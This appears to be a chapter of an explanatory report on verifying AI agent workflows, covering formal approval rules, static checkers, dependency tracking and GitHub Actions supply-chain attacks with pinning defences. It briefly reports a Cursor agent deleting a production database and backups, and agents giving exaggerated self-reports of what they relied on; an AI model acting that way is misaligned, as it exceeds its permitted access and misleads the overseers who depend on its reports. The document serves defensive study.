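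Log checks can also reveal where a process departs from its usual course. Barbaro and colleagues derived 129 rules from a log of 975 building permit cases in the Netherlands and found at least one violation of 77 of them. In three cases, for example, officials set the status of a decision without taking either of the two steps that should come before it. Because an algorithm had inferred the process from the same log, these violations are unusual cases to investigate rather than evidence that anyone broke the law.

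### From a company's rule to a formula

Software can run the checks automatically, but people mostly have to write the formulas by hand. López and Hildebrandt reviewed 46 studies, published up to September 2017, that used formal methods to check processes against regulations. In 41 of them, people had to formalize the regulations manually. Only 21 studies translated actual regulatory documents, and none reported formalizing a whole law. Model checking was the most common technique, used in 13 studies.

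One of the review's examples shows how easily a formula can differ from the text it translates. A bank may open an account only if the risk is low, and otherwise must not open it. The formula requires the risk to be low whenever the bank grants a request and high whenever it denies one. The second requirement goes further than the text, because it would forbid the bank to turn away a low-risk customer for any other reason, such as an incomplete form.

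The rule "No posting before approval" is also ambiguous, with at least three reasonable meanings if the agent can compute and post invoices more than once.

| Meaning | Formula | A run it wrongly allows |
|---|---|---|
| The manager has approved at least once | (not E) weak-until approve | C, approve, E, C, E |
| Each posting needs a new approval | Alternate precedence of approve and E | C, approve, C, E |
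| Each new set of invoices needs approval | always (C ⇒ ((not E) weak-until approve)) | C, approve, E, E |

In the first run, the agent posts a corrected set of invoices that the manager never saw. In the second, the agent recomputes the invoices after the approval and posts the new ones. In the third, the agent posts the approved invoices twice. The second and third rules together exclude all three runs. López and Hildebrandt suggest that language models could help with translation, although the early results they cite are mixed. A current model could probably write any of these formulas, but the company would still have to specify which meaning it intended.

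Laws are also hard to express as formulas because lawmakers sometimes leave a passage ambiguous on purpose so that officials can use their judgement, while a formula can have only one meaning. Laws also contain exceptions, and a specific law may override a general one. Temporal logic has no built-in concepts of permission or obligation, so some researchers prefer languages that have them. Formal Contract Logic, for example, can express a duty together with a second duty that applies if someone breaks the first. The company could require approval before posting, and a reversing entry if the agent posts without it. Under the approval rule alone, a run that posts without approval is equally a violation whether or not the agent reverses the entry.

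Rules change too, and only about 13 percent of the studies dealt with changes in the law. None of the methods for generating compliant processes considered cases already under way when the law changes. If the company introduces the approval rule while December's invoices are waiting for the manager, someone has to decide whether the rule applies to those invoices.

The review predates the newest tools. López and Hildebrandt report that Danish government bodies now widely use DCR graphs, a rule-based notation similar in spirit to Declare. The software comes from a company that grew out of their research project, so they aren't neutral, but such use suggests that rule-based models can work outside research.

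## Do such checks find faults in real agent workflows?

Static checks, which examine a workflow without running it, have found dozens of faults in open-source projects, and developers have fixed many of them. There is much less evidence that the checks have prevented harm. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents, and rated the certainty of the evidence "very low" for seven of the field's nine main claims. Their systematic search ended in May 2026, before two large studies of real code appeared.

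### From code to a graph

Most agent workflows exist only as code, and few developers would draw one as a graph by hand for a checker. *Agentproof* (March 2026) presents a tool that automatically extracts the graph from workflows written in four frameworks. LangGraph's compiled workflows already contain steps and arrows, so the tool can read them almost directly. In CrewAI, the developer lists tasks, and a setting determines whether they run in sequence or under a manager agent. For AutoGen, the tool builds the graph from the order in which agents send messages. Google's Agent Development Kit nests sequences, parallel groups and loops, which the tool flattens into one graph. It also labels each step by type, such as tool call, language model, router or human.

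It then checks that:

- the run can reach every end step
- every step the run can reach has a route to an end step
- every step except an end step has an outgoing arrow
- every arrow out of a router has a condition
- the workflow contains a human step, if the company requires one
- every tool step names its tools

If a check fails, the tool usually shows a path to the fault. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The tool reports the path from the start to the drafting step, where the run gets stuck.

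Developers can add ordering rules in a small language with seven forms. The tool turns each rule into an automaton and combines it with the graph, much like the check of the approval rule. But the language makes it easy to write the wrong rule. The paper's example for software deployment requires an approval after a deployment, so an agent could follow the rule and still deploy before getting approval. None of the seven forms directly expresses "no posting before approval".

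The paper proves that if this check finds no violation, no path through the graph breaks the rule. The proof assumes that the extracted graph matches the code. Because the check covers every branch, the proof doesn't depend on how a model chooses between them, but the check can raise false alarms about routes the model would never take.

The proof also treats a run as a single path, so it can miss violations when branches run in parallel. Suppose two branches each draft an email and then have it reviewed, and the rule requires a review before the next draft. Each path obeys the rule, but in a real run both drafts could come before either review.

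The evidence for the tool is limited because its developers wrote all 18 test workflows and deliberately included faults. Five had structural faults, including a brainstorming group whose agents took turns forever. Ten had no human step, but whether that is a fault depends on the company. The reported precision of 75 percent, with one false alarm, implies that three of these ten were clear violations and six were debatable. These results show that the tool can find planted faults, but not how common such faults are in real workflows.

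Apart from human steps, the extraction was correct on all 27 small test cases. In LangGraph, the tool identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would classify a step called "manager decides" as a model call and report that the invoice run has no human step.

### Faults that developers had reported

*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (November 2026) begins with 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 agent frameworks and classifies 783 of them as workflow bugs, in six categories.

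| Category | Possible example in the invoice run |
|---|---|
| Stalled or runaway workflow | The agent keeps correcting the invoices and never reaches an end |
| Broken data handoff | The export produces a spreadsheet, but the next step accepts only a list |
| Misrouted dispatch | The router selects "send_invoice", but the step is called "send_invoices" |
| Corrupted shared state | Two agents compute invoices in parallel, and one overwrites the other's results |
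| Unwired subflow | A nested workflow for converting currencies never receives the date it needs |
| Role or interrupt violation | The agent asks for approval before there are any invoices |

Only about a quarter of the bugs were visible in the steps and arrows alone. The others depended on details such as how the workflow combines two simultaneous writes. These proportions don't apply to all agent failures, because the study counted only bugs that are detectable from the workflow's definition.

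The paper's tool, APSIS, converts workflows from six frameworks into a common format that includes such details, then uses 12 detectors to search for patterns. One detector reports loops with no valid exit. Another reports cases where two steps can write to the same variable at the same time and the framework would keep only the last value.

The test used 135 faulty workflows from the reports, each paired with its corrected version. APSIS detected 84 percent of the faulty workflows and wrongly reported a fault in 8 percent of the corrected ones. It detected half of the faulty workflows when it used only structural patterns. The frameworks' own validators accepted all 135. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4 flagged 77 to 88 percent of the faulty workflows, but also 49 to 67 percent of the corrected ones, so most of their warnings would be hard to trust. APSIS did clearly better on this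 test, but its score may be inflated because its detectors and the test cases come from the same collection of reports.

A clean result means only that none of the 12 detectors found a match. The paper doesn't prove that a workflow without warnings is safe. APSIS allows for any choice a router might make, but it doesn't assess whether a model's answer is right.

Its detector for dead-end branches could also miss a fault in the invoice run. The detector accepts a human step as an end, because a run can pause there. Suppose the router sends runs above 1,000 dollars to the manager, and the developer forgets the arrow from the manager to the next step. The detector wouldn't report the missing arrow, but Agentproof's check for outgoing arrows would.

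### Faults that nobody had reported

The most convincing result comes from applying APSIS to more than 40 actively maintained open-source projects, because the bugs it found there weren't planted and the people who confirmed them hadn't built the tool. It found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 repositories, and the maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. The paper doesn't report how many false alarms APSIS raised in these projects.

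Some of the bugs would be easy to miss in testing. In an example workflow from NVIDIA, parallel steps wrote summaries to the same list without a rule for merging them. The workflow could lose a summary or crash, but only on batches large enough for two steps to write at once. Two other bugs involved review and approval. One workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer. In another project, an approval could resume the wrong run. In the invoice run, a bug like that could let the manager's approval for December release a different set of invoices.

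*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 6,549 repositories for one kind of fault, loops that can repeat model calls or other costly actions without an effective limit. Its tool, IAL-Scan, reconstructs each loop from the code and checks whether a limit covers all of it. For example, a limit on an inner agent's turns doesn't stop an outer loop from starting that agent again. In one NVIDIA assistant, if the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on the number of retries.

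The researchers confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, about 0.7 percent of the repositories. The true share is probably higher, because comparisons with two other methods found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. The loops were confirmed by the researchers' own review, whereas the APSIS bugs were confirmed by maintainers.

The raw static analysis also produced 272 false alarms among its 340 warnings. GPT-5.5 then cut the list to 74 warnings, keeping all 68 real faults and only six false alarms. But when Hou and colleagues repeated this filtering twice, the model kept only 64 and 60 of the real faults. A developer who uses a model to filter warnings may therefore lose a real fault without noticing.

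### Did any of these faults cause harm?

*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* opens with examples of agent failures. The coding agent Devin worked for over a day on a task it couldn't complete. A Cursor agent deleted a company's production database and its backups, though the company later recovered the data from an internal snapshot. In a third case, two agents passed work back and forth until the bill reached $47,000 for a run that should have cost less than $50.

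APSIS didn't find any of these faults in advance. The $47,000 loop had no exit, so the loop detector could have caught it before the run. The database case is less clear, because the agent's credentials also gave it more access than it needed, and a workflow graph may not show what a credential permits.

Neither study reports that the faults it found had caused losses. Hou and colleagues list excessive costs as a possible consequence of 65 of their 68 loops.

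### Conditions before and after each step

A workflow can have the right arrows and still fail because a step doesn't receive the information it needs. To address this, *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each step a precondition, which must hold before it starts, and a postcondition, which should hold after it finishes. Both are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

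In the invoice run, the step that computes the invoices could have the precondition "there is an exchange rate for every currency in the orders" and the postcondition "every invoice has a customer and an amount". If the sending step requires an email address for each customer, and no earlier step has a postcondition that guarantees one, the check fails before the run starts.

The proof that the steps fit together depends on an assumption called LLMExec. For every step s and every situation Π:

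if Π satisfies the precondition of s, the model can turn Π into a situation Π′ that satisfies the postcondition of s.

With this assumption, Lean can carry each step's postconditions forward and check that they meet the preconditions of later steps. The assumption is stronger than it may look, because it covers everything that happens inside a step. It is also only an assumption that the model *can* succeed, so the proof doesn't establish that it will. After a run, software or another model can check whether each postcondition held.

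In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote workflows for two tasks. For each task, the researchers randomly chose three workflows that passed the check and three that failed it, and five other models ran them. On 50 difficult software problems, workflows that passed the check succeeded in 58.3 percent of attempts, compared with 43.5 percent for those that failed it. On questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6 and 27.5 percent. The check seems to identify better workflows, but about 42 percent of attempts at the software problems failed even when the workflow had passed.

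With only three workflows in each group, the difference could partly reflect other qualities of those workflows. A repair experiment gives more direct evidence. In one failing workflow, the steps had instructions to use earlier findings but ran without the conversation that contained them. When the researchers gave the steps access to the conversation, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52 to 62 percent.

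A language model also wrote the conditions, so the proof is only as reliable as that translation. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 errors, most of which made a condition too lenient. Correcting them didn't change which workflows passed, but this result may not carry over to other specification languages. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, models correctly translated only 25 to 34 percent of descriptions into a formal planning language.

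### Workflows that cannot deadlock

Deadlock is more likely when each agent runs its own program and coordinates with the others by sending messages. If the manager refuses the invoices, for example, the ledger agent might wait forever for an approval message. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, prevent this by generating all the programs from one shared description.

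A message sequence chart has a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them. In the researchers' system, ZipperGen, the developer describes the whole exchange as a single text with the same structure. The software then derives each participant's program:

- A message from one participant to another becomes a "send" in the first program and a matching "receive" in the second.
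- An action, such as a model call, goes only into the program of the participant that performs it.
- Each decision belongs to one participant, whose program tells everyone involved in either branch which one it has chosen.

After a refusal, the ledger agent would receive a message that the run has taken the other branch, so it would stop expecting an approval.

Bollig and colleagues prove, one language construct at a time, that every partial run of the generated programs can continue to a proper end. The hardest case is two parts in sequence, because one agent may start the second part while another is still in the first. A key lemma shows that the first part can always finish in a way that is consistent with what has already happened in the second. The proof assistant Lean has checked the whole proof.

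The proof treats model calls, tools and people as black boxes. It assumes that every loop ends, and it doesn't guarantee that a call returns or that its answer is correct.

A workflow that is free of deadlock can also contain an ineffective approval. In the paper's first example, a human reviews a plan while another agent is already carrying it out, so the review can influence the final summary but can't stop the work. For the review to be able to stop the work, a developer has to put the approval before the action in the shared description. The generated programs will then keep that order.

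The same guarantee applies when a language model writes the description during a run. The model doesn't have to match every "send" with a "receive" itself, and the software rejects descriptions with errors in syntax or data types. In a small test, models wrote workflows that split a calculation among three agents. GPT-4.1, an older model, wrote ten, and the software accepted all of them on the first attempt. All ten ran to the end, but only six gave the right answer. The other four misapplied an instruction about division by zero and returned −10 instead of 0.

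## Which dependencies does the graph leave out?

Suppose the company has added the arrow from D to E, so nothing reaches the ledger before the manager's decision. The graph now allows the steps to run in four different orders. Then a developer changes two steps. When the agent posts the invoices (E), it also writes a number for each one to a shared table, and when it sends the invoices (F), it reads the numbers from that table. Nobody adds an arrow from E to F.

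Two of the four orders are now wrong (A, B, C, D, F, E and B, A, C, D, F, E), because the agent sends the invoices before they have numbers. A test can easily miss this, since every invoice comes out right if the developer runs the steps one at a time from A to F. With two agents, E and F both start at minute 20. F looks up the first numbers straight away, but E doesn't finish until minute 22, so some customers may get an invoice with no number.

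The checks for form, soundness and approval would all pass. The fault is an undeclared dependency, meaning that one step depends on another but the graph has no arrow between them. Adding the arrow E → F leaves only the two correct orders. It also lengthens the critical path from 23 to 25 minutes, because A, C, D, E and F then have to run one after another.

A rule from Coetzee and colleagues would catch the fault if somebody knew what each step reads and writes. Two steps conflict if one writes something the other reads or writes. A run is valid if the graph has a path between every two conflicting steps. Coetzee and colleagues prove that a valid run gives the same result as any other schedule the graph permits, as long as the steps are deterministic and the starting state is the same. Roughly, two consecutive steps with no path between them don't conflict, so swapping them doesn't change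 the result, and a series of such swaps can turn any permitted order into any other.

In the invoice run, A and B have no path between them and don't need one, because they share nothing. E and F need a path because they share the table. The rule is easy to apply once the list of reads and writes is complete. Researchers have mainly studied software builds to measure how often such lists are incomplete.

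### Missing and redundant dependencies in builds

A missing dependency can spoil a parallel build, as in the earlier example with Make. It can also spoil an incremental build, in which the tool repeats only the tasks that a change affects. The tool may keep an out-of-date result because the graph doesn't link that result to the changed file. In the invoice run, if the company corrected an exchange rate and the software repeated only the steps that declare the rates as an input, a missing B → C would leave the old invoices in place.

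A redundant dependency is one that a developer declared but the task doesn't use. It makes tasks wait and can cause an incremental build to repeat them unnecessarily.

Sotiropoulos, Chaliasos and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds*, present a tool called BuildFS that finds missing dependencies by watching a single full build. It marks where each task begins and ends, and notes what the task has declared. A tracing program records every file the task touches in between. BuildFS then looks for three kinds of fault:

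- **Missing input:** a task reads a file that its declared inputs don't cover.
- **Missing output:** a task writes a file that its declared outputs don't cover.
- **Ordering violation:** two tasks use the same file, at least one of them writes it, and no chain of dependencies fixes which goes first.

The invoice number case would be an ordering violation. BuildFS can find such a violation even when a build ran in the right order and succeeded, because it checks whether the graph guaranteed that order.

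The tests covered 612 projects that use Make or Gradle, a build tool popular for Java. BuildFS found faults in 324 of them.

| Build tool | Projects tested | With missing inputs | With missing outputs | With ordering violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradle | 312 | 58 | 20 | 25 |
| Make | 300 | 249 | Not applicable | 5 |

More than half of the projects had a fault, and most of the faults were missing inputs. BuildFS found 15,740 Make rules with missing inputs, most of them involving header files, which contain definitions that several source files share. A header file normally exists before the build starts, so leaving it out of a rule breaks incremental builds but doesn't put two tasks in the wrong order. Ordering violations, the kind of fault that matters for the invoice number, appeared in 30 projects, or about 5 percent.

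Dependencies missing from the graph can still cause harm. In Caffeine, a popular open-source project, one task generated source files and another packed them for upload. The graph had no dependency between the two tasks, so the build could upload an empty package. Caffeine's developers fixed this fault. Across 45 projects, developers fixed 235 of the faults that Sotiropoulos and colleagues reported.

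BuildFS took 21 seconds on average to build and check a Make project. An earlier tool, mkcheck, took 3,390 seconds because it touches the source files one at a time and starts a new incremental build for each. On one large project, mkcheck took 3.3 days.

Even one full build per check is slow for a large project that changes many times a day. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents EChecker, a tool for C and C++ programs that traces a full build only at the start. After each change, it updates its list of actual dependencies by tracing the incremental build, reading the `#include` lines in source files, and rebuilding any target whose build command has changed. It then compares this list with the declared dependencies to find both missing and redundant ones.

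Across 240 changes to 12 projects, EChecker reported 1,635 missing and 663 redundant dependencies, and only 32 of these reports were false alarms. All but seven of the genuine redundant dependencies were in a single project, the Python language. BuildFS couldn't process two of the 12 projects. On the other ten, it raised 187 false alarms and missed 206 real faults. EChecker was a median of 16 times faster than BuildFS, and a few very large gains raised the average to 85 times. EChecker took about 12 minutes to check 20 changes to Python, while BuildFS took 104.

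Lyu and colleagues confirmed that a dependency was redundant by removing it and checking that the target still built. The same test would be dangerous for the invoice run. The agent could post and send every invoice without the manager's decision, so the arrows D → E and D → F would count as redundant. Somebody has to mark such ordering dependencies as company rules before software removes redundant arrows.

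### Sandboxes, traces and inferred dependencies

One remedy is to make a task with an undeclared dependency fail immediately. Lyu and colleagues explain that the build tool Bazel runs each task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks access to any file the task hasn't declared. In a sandbox, F would fail in its first test, even in a serial run, because it couldn't open the table of invoice numbers. The developer would then have to declare the table as an input of F. If E declares the table as an output, software can add the arrow between E and F.

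A sandbox doesn't reveal redundant dependencies, since a step with access to more than it needs still works. It is also only as strict as the declarations, so if every step declares the whole shared folder, the sandbox hides none of the files in it.

Many dependencies are on things other than files. Coetzee and colleagues list some that build tools usually don't track, including the time, remote databases, web services and the versions of the tools. A task can even depend on a file that doesn't exist. Suppose step C applies a discount list if there is one. In November there is no list, so C charges full prices. If another step creates one in December, C's result depends on whether that step runs first, but a record of the files C opened in November wouldn't include a discount list.

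Tracing has a similar weakness, because it shows only what a step did in one run. If F reads the shared table only for customers abroad, a test with only domestic customers won't reveal the dependency. BuildFS misses any faulty access that doesn't occur during the build it watches, and EChecker checks only the current build configuration. Tracing also takes time, and BuildFS roughly doubled build time.

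*Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt, 2020) goes further and removes the need to declare dependencies. In its tool, Rattle, a build is a plain list of commands in an order that works. Rattle traces the files each command reads and writes, and on the next build it skips a command if those files haven't changed. It also uses the record of the last build to predict which commands are unlikely to interfere with the others, and starts some of those early so that they run in parallel.

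If the guess is wrong, the trace shows a hazard, such as a command writing to a file that another command has already read. Rattle then restarts the build without guessing. Spall and colleagues prove that if running the commands in the listed order causes no hazards, any other run without hazards, whether reordered or parallel, produces the same files. In a run without hazards, a command can read only original inputs that no command changes or files that an earlier command has finished writing. The first command to write anything therefore writes the same contents in every such run, so the next one reads the same contents, and so on through the build.

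If the invoice table were a file, Rattle would record on the first run that F reads what E writes, and it would keep E before F. If the developer had listed F before E, Rattle would report a hazard, because E would write to a table that F had already read.

Rattle also found a real missing dependency in the text editor Vim. One change affected a file that every compiled part of the program indirectly includes. Rattle detected the change, but the file wasn't in Make's list, so Make rebuilt too little. The omission seems to have done no harm that time, though only by luck.

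Rattle can't trace some programs, and it can't identify which files a command used until the command ends. Building a small program with Rattle took 7 percent longer than with Make on Linux and 46 percent longer on Windows. Rattle's first build also runs one command at a time, so with four threads, Make's first build of the large project Node.js was nearly four times as fast.

Restarting is the bigger obstacle for an agent. Rattle can rebuild a file after a wrong guess, but an agent can't recall 400 emails it has already sent. It could safely start fetching the exchange rates early, but it shouldn't send anything based on a guess.

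### When agents share files, databases and a conversation

*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes parallel reads as relatively safe and warns that parallel writes, such as database updates, can leave a system in an inconsistent state. That is a sensible starting point, but a read is safe only while no other step is changing what it reads. The invoice number goes wrong even though only one step writes to the table.

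Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, a different team from the one behind EChecker, measured such a fault on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that run many services. One agent had to find and repair every service that was running a faulty version of its software. Another had to create a trial copy of one of these services. The events happened in this order:

1. The repair agent listed the services and found three to fix.
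2. The other agent looked up the version of one of the three, which was still faulty, and created a copy with the same version.
3. The repair agent fixed the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version and was due to receive live traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the right version.

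The fault came from what the agents read, even though they had been given different things to write, which is a common precaution. One changed existing services and the other created a new one. An agent's reads are hard to list in advance because agents search whole folders and decide what to look at as they go, and a planner can't draw an arrow for a read nobody has anticipated.

In ten workloads where agents competed for the same resources, uncoordinated agents passed 13 percent of trials. The workloads were chosen for their conflicts, so ordinary jobs should fail much less often. Locking everything an agent had read or written until it finished was barely faster than running the agents one after another, because agents hold their locks for minutes and often deadlock.

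CoAgent instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides whether its work is affected. If writes happen in the wrong order, software undoes and repeats them. Correctness was within 5 percent of running the agents one at a time, and the work finished 1.4 times as fast. However, the method relies on the model's judgement, and a cheap model misjudged whether a notification was relevant in 5 percent of trials. The method also needs a way to undo each write, and a sent email can't be undone.

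*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to programming agents that share one folder. Its system, STORM, rejects an agent's write if any file the agent has read has since changed, and reports what is out of date so the agent can try again. A manager agent also assigns separate files to the others, which reduces conflicts but doesn't eliminate them, because the agents still need some of the same files.

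The experiments compared STORM with giving each agent its own copy of the folder and merging the copies later, on 16 programming projects. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average pass rate per project was 82.5 percent for STORM and 63.8 percent for separate copies. STORM also beat separate copies with Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With those two models, a single agent had a slightly higher average than STORM, but STORM passed more tests in total.

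STORM can't detect that two agents are making incompatible assumptions if both have read the latest files. It also checks only file writes. If F read an old invoice number and then sent an email, STORM would have no write to reject.

An agent can also use information that is already in its conversation, without opening anything. If one model fetches the exchange rates and then computes the invoices, a trace of step C may show no read. OrchBench required plans to list each transfer of information between agents, but no one lists the transfers that happen within one conversation.

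Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, tried to measure how much a task graph leaves out. S-Bus records which shared documents each agent requests from a server, and rejects an agent's work if another document the agent relied on has changed. In one example, an agent switches a project to a different type of database while two others are still writing code for the old one, and no error appears without such a check.

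In the main test, only 26.1 percent of the agents' references to shared documents came with a request in the same step. The rest were hidden, meaning that they referred to something already in the conversation. A log of the whole session covered 99.8 percent of the references the agents reported, but a human annotator judged about half of these self-reports to be exaggerated. Khan therefore estimates that the log covered less than 70 percent of what the agents actually relied on. The test used an old model, gpt-4o-mini, and the hidden share depends heavily on the job. In another test with a single agent, only about 7 percent of references were hidden. Even so, a log of tool calls is an incomplete record of an agent's dependencies.

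### Recovering the arrows from a finished run

Zhao's GRADE recovers as many dependencies as it can from the logs of agent runs. It turns each run into a graph with two layers, one for the order of events and one for what each step relied on. It grades each dependency as "observed" if the log shows the access, "declared" if a developer added logging to record it, or "inferred" if it rests on an assumption, such as that every step used everything before it.

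Even an observed access doesn't show which earlier step it depends on. GRADE therefore needs rules for linking one step to another, and these rules differ between the six collections of runs that Zhao studied.

| Collection | Rule for drawing a dependency |
|---|---|
| tau-bench (database tasks) | An important write depends on every earlier read of the database |
| tau2-bench (database tasks) | A step depends on the latest earlier step that produced an identifier it uses |
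| Three sets of programming tasks and one of web tasks | An access depends on the latest earlier access to the same resource |

If the invoice job ran serially and succeeded, the last rule would make F depend on E, because both use the table and E used it first. A developer could compare this with the plan and find the missing arrow before it caused a failure, though Zhao doesn't test this use. If F happened to run first, the rule would still link the two steps but would wrongly make E depend on F. An observed dependency also shows only that two steps used the same thing, so the graph would look the same if F had opened the table just to check a customer's address.

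Zhao tested whether the recovered dependencies help predict which runs fail. A baseline statistical model used only the size of a run, measured by its numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. A second model added four measures of the dependency graph, such as the length of its longest chain. Zhao scored both models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random failed run than to a random successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

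With the dependency measures, the score rose from 0.663 to 0.804 on SWE-Gym and from 0.628 to 0.713 on SWE-agent, which are both sets of programming tasks. It also rose from 0.619 to 0.665 on tau-bench, but stayed about the same or fell slightly on the other three collections.

The gains are fragile. When Zhao allowed for the choice of tasks, only the gain on SWE-Gym remained clearly above zero, and SWE-agent had too few suitable tasks to tell. The gain on SWE-Gym disappeared when the baseline could use the number of steps more flexibly. A graph in which every step depends on all earlier ones scored 0.828 on SWE-Gym, higher than the recovered graph, although it contains no information about what any step used.

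In a test planned in advance, Zhao kept the number of earlier steps that each step depended on but changed which steps those were. If the specific dependencies mattered, the real graph should have predicted failure better than the altered one. The average difference across the six collections was −0.0003, and no collection showed a reliable difference. The test could have missed a real effect, because two of the four measures can't change when the dependencies are altered this way.

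The dependency measures did better when Zhao trained the model on five collections and tested it on the sixth each time. They beat chance on all six, while run size did worse than chance on two. However, this held for only one type of statistical model. So far, the overall shape of a run's dependencies gives little reason to distrust the run, but a single dependency that appears in the log and not in the plan, such as F's dependence on E, is worth checking.

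## What if a step does something other than its label says?

A graph with every arrow it needs can still mislead a reviewer, because someone can change the code behind a step after the review. Suppose step B of the invoice run, "fetch exchange rates", runs a program that another company publishes. If the program's code changes between December and January but its version number doesn't, the plan will look the same, even though step B may now also copy the customer list to a stranger's server.

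Attackers have done this several times to software delivery pipelines, the automated steps that test, build and release a program whenever its developers change it. On GitHub Actions, a widely used pipeline service, developers describe the steps in a workflow file and can include ready-made steps, called actions, that other people publish. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* gives this example:

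```
steps:
  - uses: actions/checkout@v4
  - uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@0.24.0
```

The first action fetches the project's code, and the second scans it for known security flaws. The text after each @ sign is a tag, a name the publisher attaches to one commit (a saved state of the action's code). When the pipeline runs, its machine downloads whatever code the tag points to and executes it with access to the pipeline's secrets, such as passwords and keys.

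Publishers can move a tag to a different commit, and often do, to give everyone who uses `v4` the latest fixes. Anyone who steals a publisher's access can move the tag too. Malicious code can then enter a workflow without any change to the files in the user's own repository (GitHub, 2026). A reviewer who compared December's workflow file with January's would find no difference.

### Three compromised actions

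The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a code change affects. On 14 and 15 March 2025, an attacker pointed its version tags, v1 through v45.0.7, to a malicious commit, according to the security company Socket (2025). Pipelines that then ran the action printed their secrets in their logs, which anyone can read if the project is public. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, mentions access keys, GitHub and npm package registry tokens, and private encryption keys among the exposed secrets.

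More than 23,000 repositories used the action, but few of them leaked secrets. The security company Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action. Of these, 614 ran the affected workflow during the attack and 218 leaked secrets, as Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports. Some of the others had specified a commit instead of a tag, and some had run the action before the tags moved. Most of the leaked secrets were GitHub tokens that expire within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought*, but others were credentials for services such as AWS and Docker.

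The second case involved trivy-action, the security scanner in the example above. On 19 March 2026, attackers moved 76 of its 77 tags to new code, by CrowdStrike's count (Snyk counts 75 of 76). That code collected credentials for cloud services, databases and other systems, then ran the real scan, so the step appeared to succeed. The names and dates on the release page stayed the same.

Phoenix Security reports that more than 10,000 workflow files use trivy-action. According to daily.dev's summary of an analysis by the security company StepSecurity, 45 of 767 public repositories had run the malicious code, and five had exposed secrets of their own, such as AWS keys. Those figures leave out private repositories, so the total is unknown. The same attackers also compromised other software, and Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives an estimate of at least 1,000 affected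 business cloud environments for the whole campaign.

In May 2026, attackers moved every tag of actions-cool/issues-helper and 15 tags of a second action from the same publisher. The Hacker News reports that the code the tags then pointed to also stole credentials from pipelines, but gives no number of affected projects.

In each case, the step kept its name, its version and its place in the workflow. Checks for cycles, soundness or the order of steps would have found nothing wrong.

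### Pinning a step to a commit

Pinning means fixing a reference to one exact version of external code. On GitHub, a developer pins code by replacing the tag with the commit's full identifier, 40 characters computed from the commit's contents and history. Changed code gets a different identifier, so the old identifier can't refer to it. According to StepSecurity, only workflows pinned to a good commit were safe in the actions-cool attack.

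GitHub lets administrators block any action that a workflow doesn't pin this way. Publishers can also mark a release as immutable, which prevents anyone from moving or deleting its tag.

But a pinned action can call other actions by tag. Suppose the company pins its exchange-rate action, and that action's file calls a helper as `currency-helper@v1`. The pin fixes that line of text, but not the code behind `v1`. If an attacker moves the helper's tag to other code, step B runs different code even though its pin is the same. To find every such reference, a reviewer would have to read the action's file, then the files of the actions it calls, and so on, much like tracing a step's ancestors in a task graph.

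An indirect dependency of this kind may have made the tj-actions attack possible. According to Cycode's *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack*, the pipeline that built changed-files used an action that in turn used reviewdog/action-setup by its tag `v1`. Attackers had compromised reviewdog/action-setup, and a token it leaked may have given them access to changed-files. Cycode calls this explanation plausible but not fully confirmed.

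### Has GitHub locked the dependencies?

In March 2026, GitHub published a plan to lock a workflow's direct and indirect dependencies. A new section of the workflow file would list the exact commit of each dependency, and a mismatch would stop the run before any job started. GitHub wanted to ensure that "every workflow executes exactly what was reviewed". It expected a public preview within three to six months and general availability in about six months.

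The feature shipped slightly late, with a preview on 14 October 2026 and general availability on 28 October. It stores the commits in a separate lockfile, `actions.lock`, rather than in the workflow file, so the workflow can go back to readable tags while the lockfile determines which code runs. In an example from *Lock your GitHub Actions* (van Kemenade, 2026), a reference with a 40-character identifier becomes `actions/checkout@v7.0.1`.

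Developers add workflows to the lockfile one at a time, though administrators can require this. *GitHub Actions の lockfile と workflow 定義がずれたとき何が起こるのか* (re_taro_, 2026) tested what happens when the lockfile and the workflow disagree.

| Disagreement | Result |
|---|---|
| The workflow uses an action or version that the lockfile lacks | The run doesn't start |
| The lockfile gives an older commit of the same action | The older code runs |
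| The lockfile gives a commit from a different action | The run fails before its first step |
| The lockfile contains an action that the workflow doesn't use | The run is unaffected |
| The lockfile doesn't include the workflow at all | The run uses whatever code the tag points to |

The older commit is the most worrying case, because someone who edits the lockfile could bring back a version with a known flaw. GitHub's command for verifying lockfiles flagged all of these disagreements, so a company can run it on every proposed change and reject any that fail.

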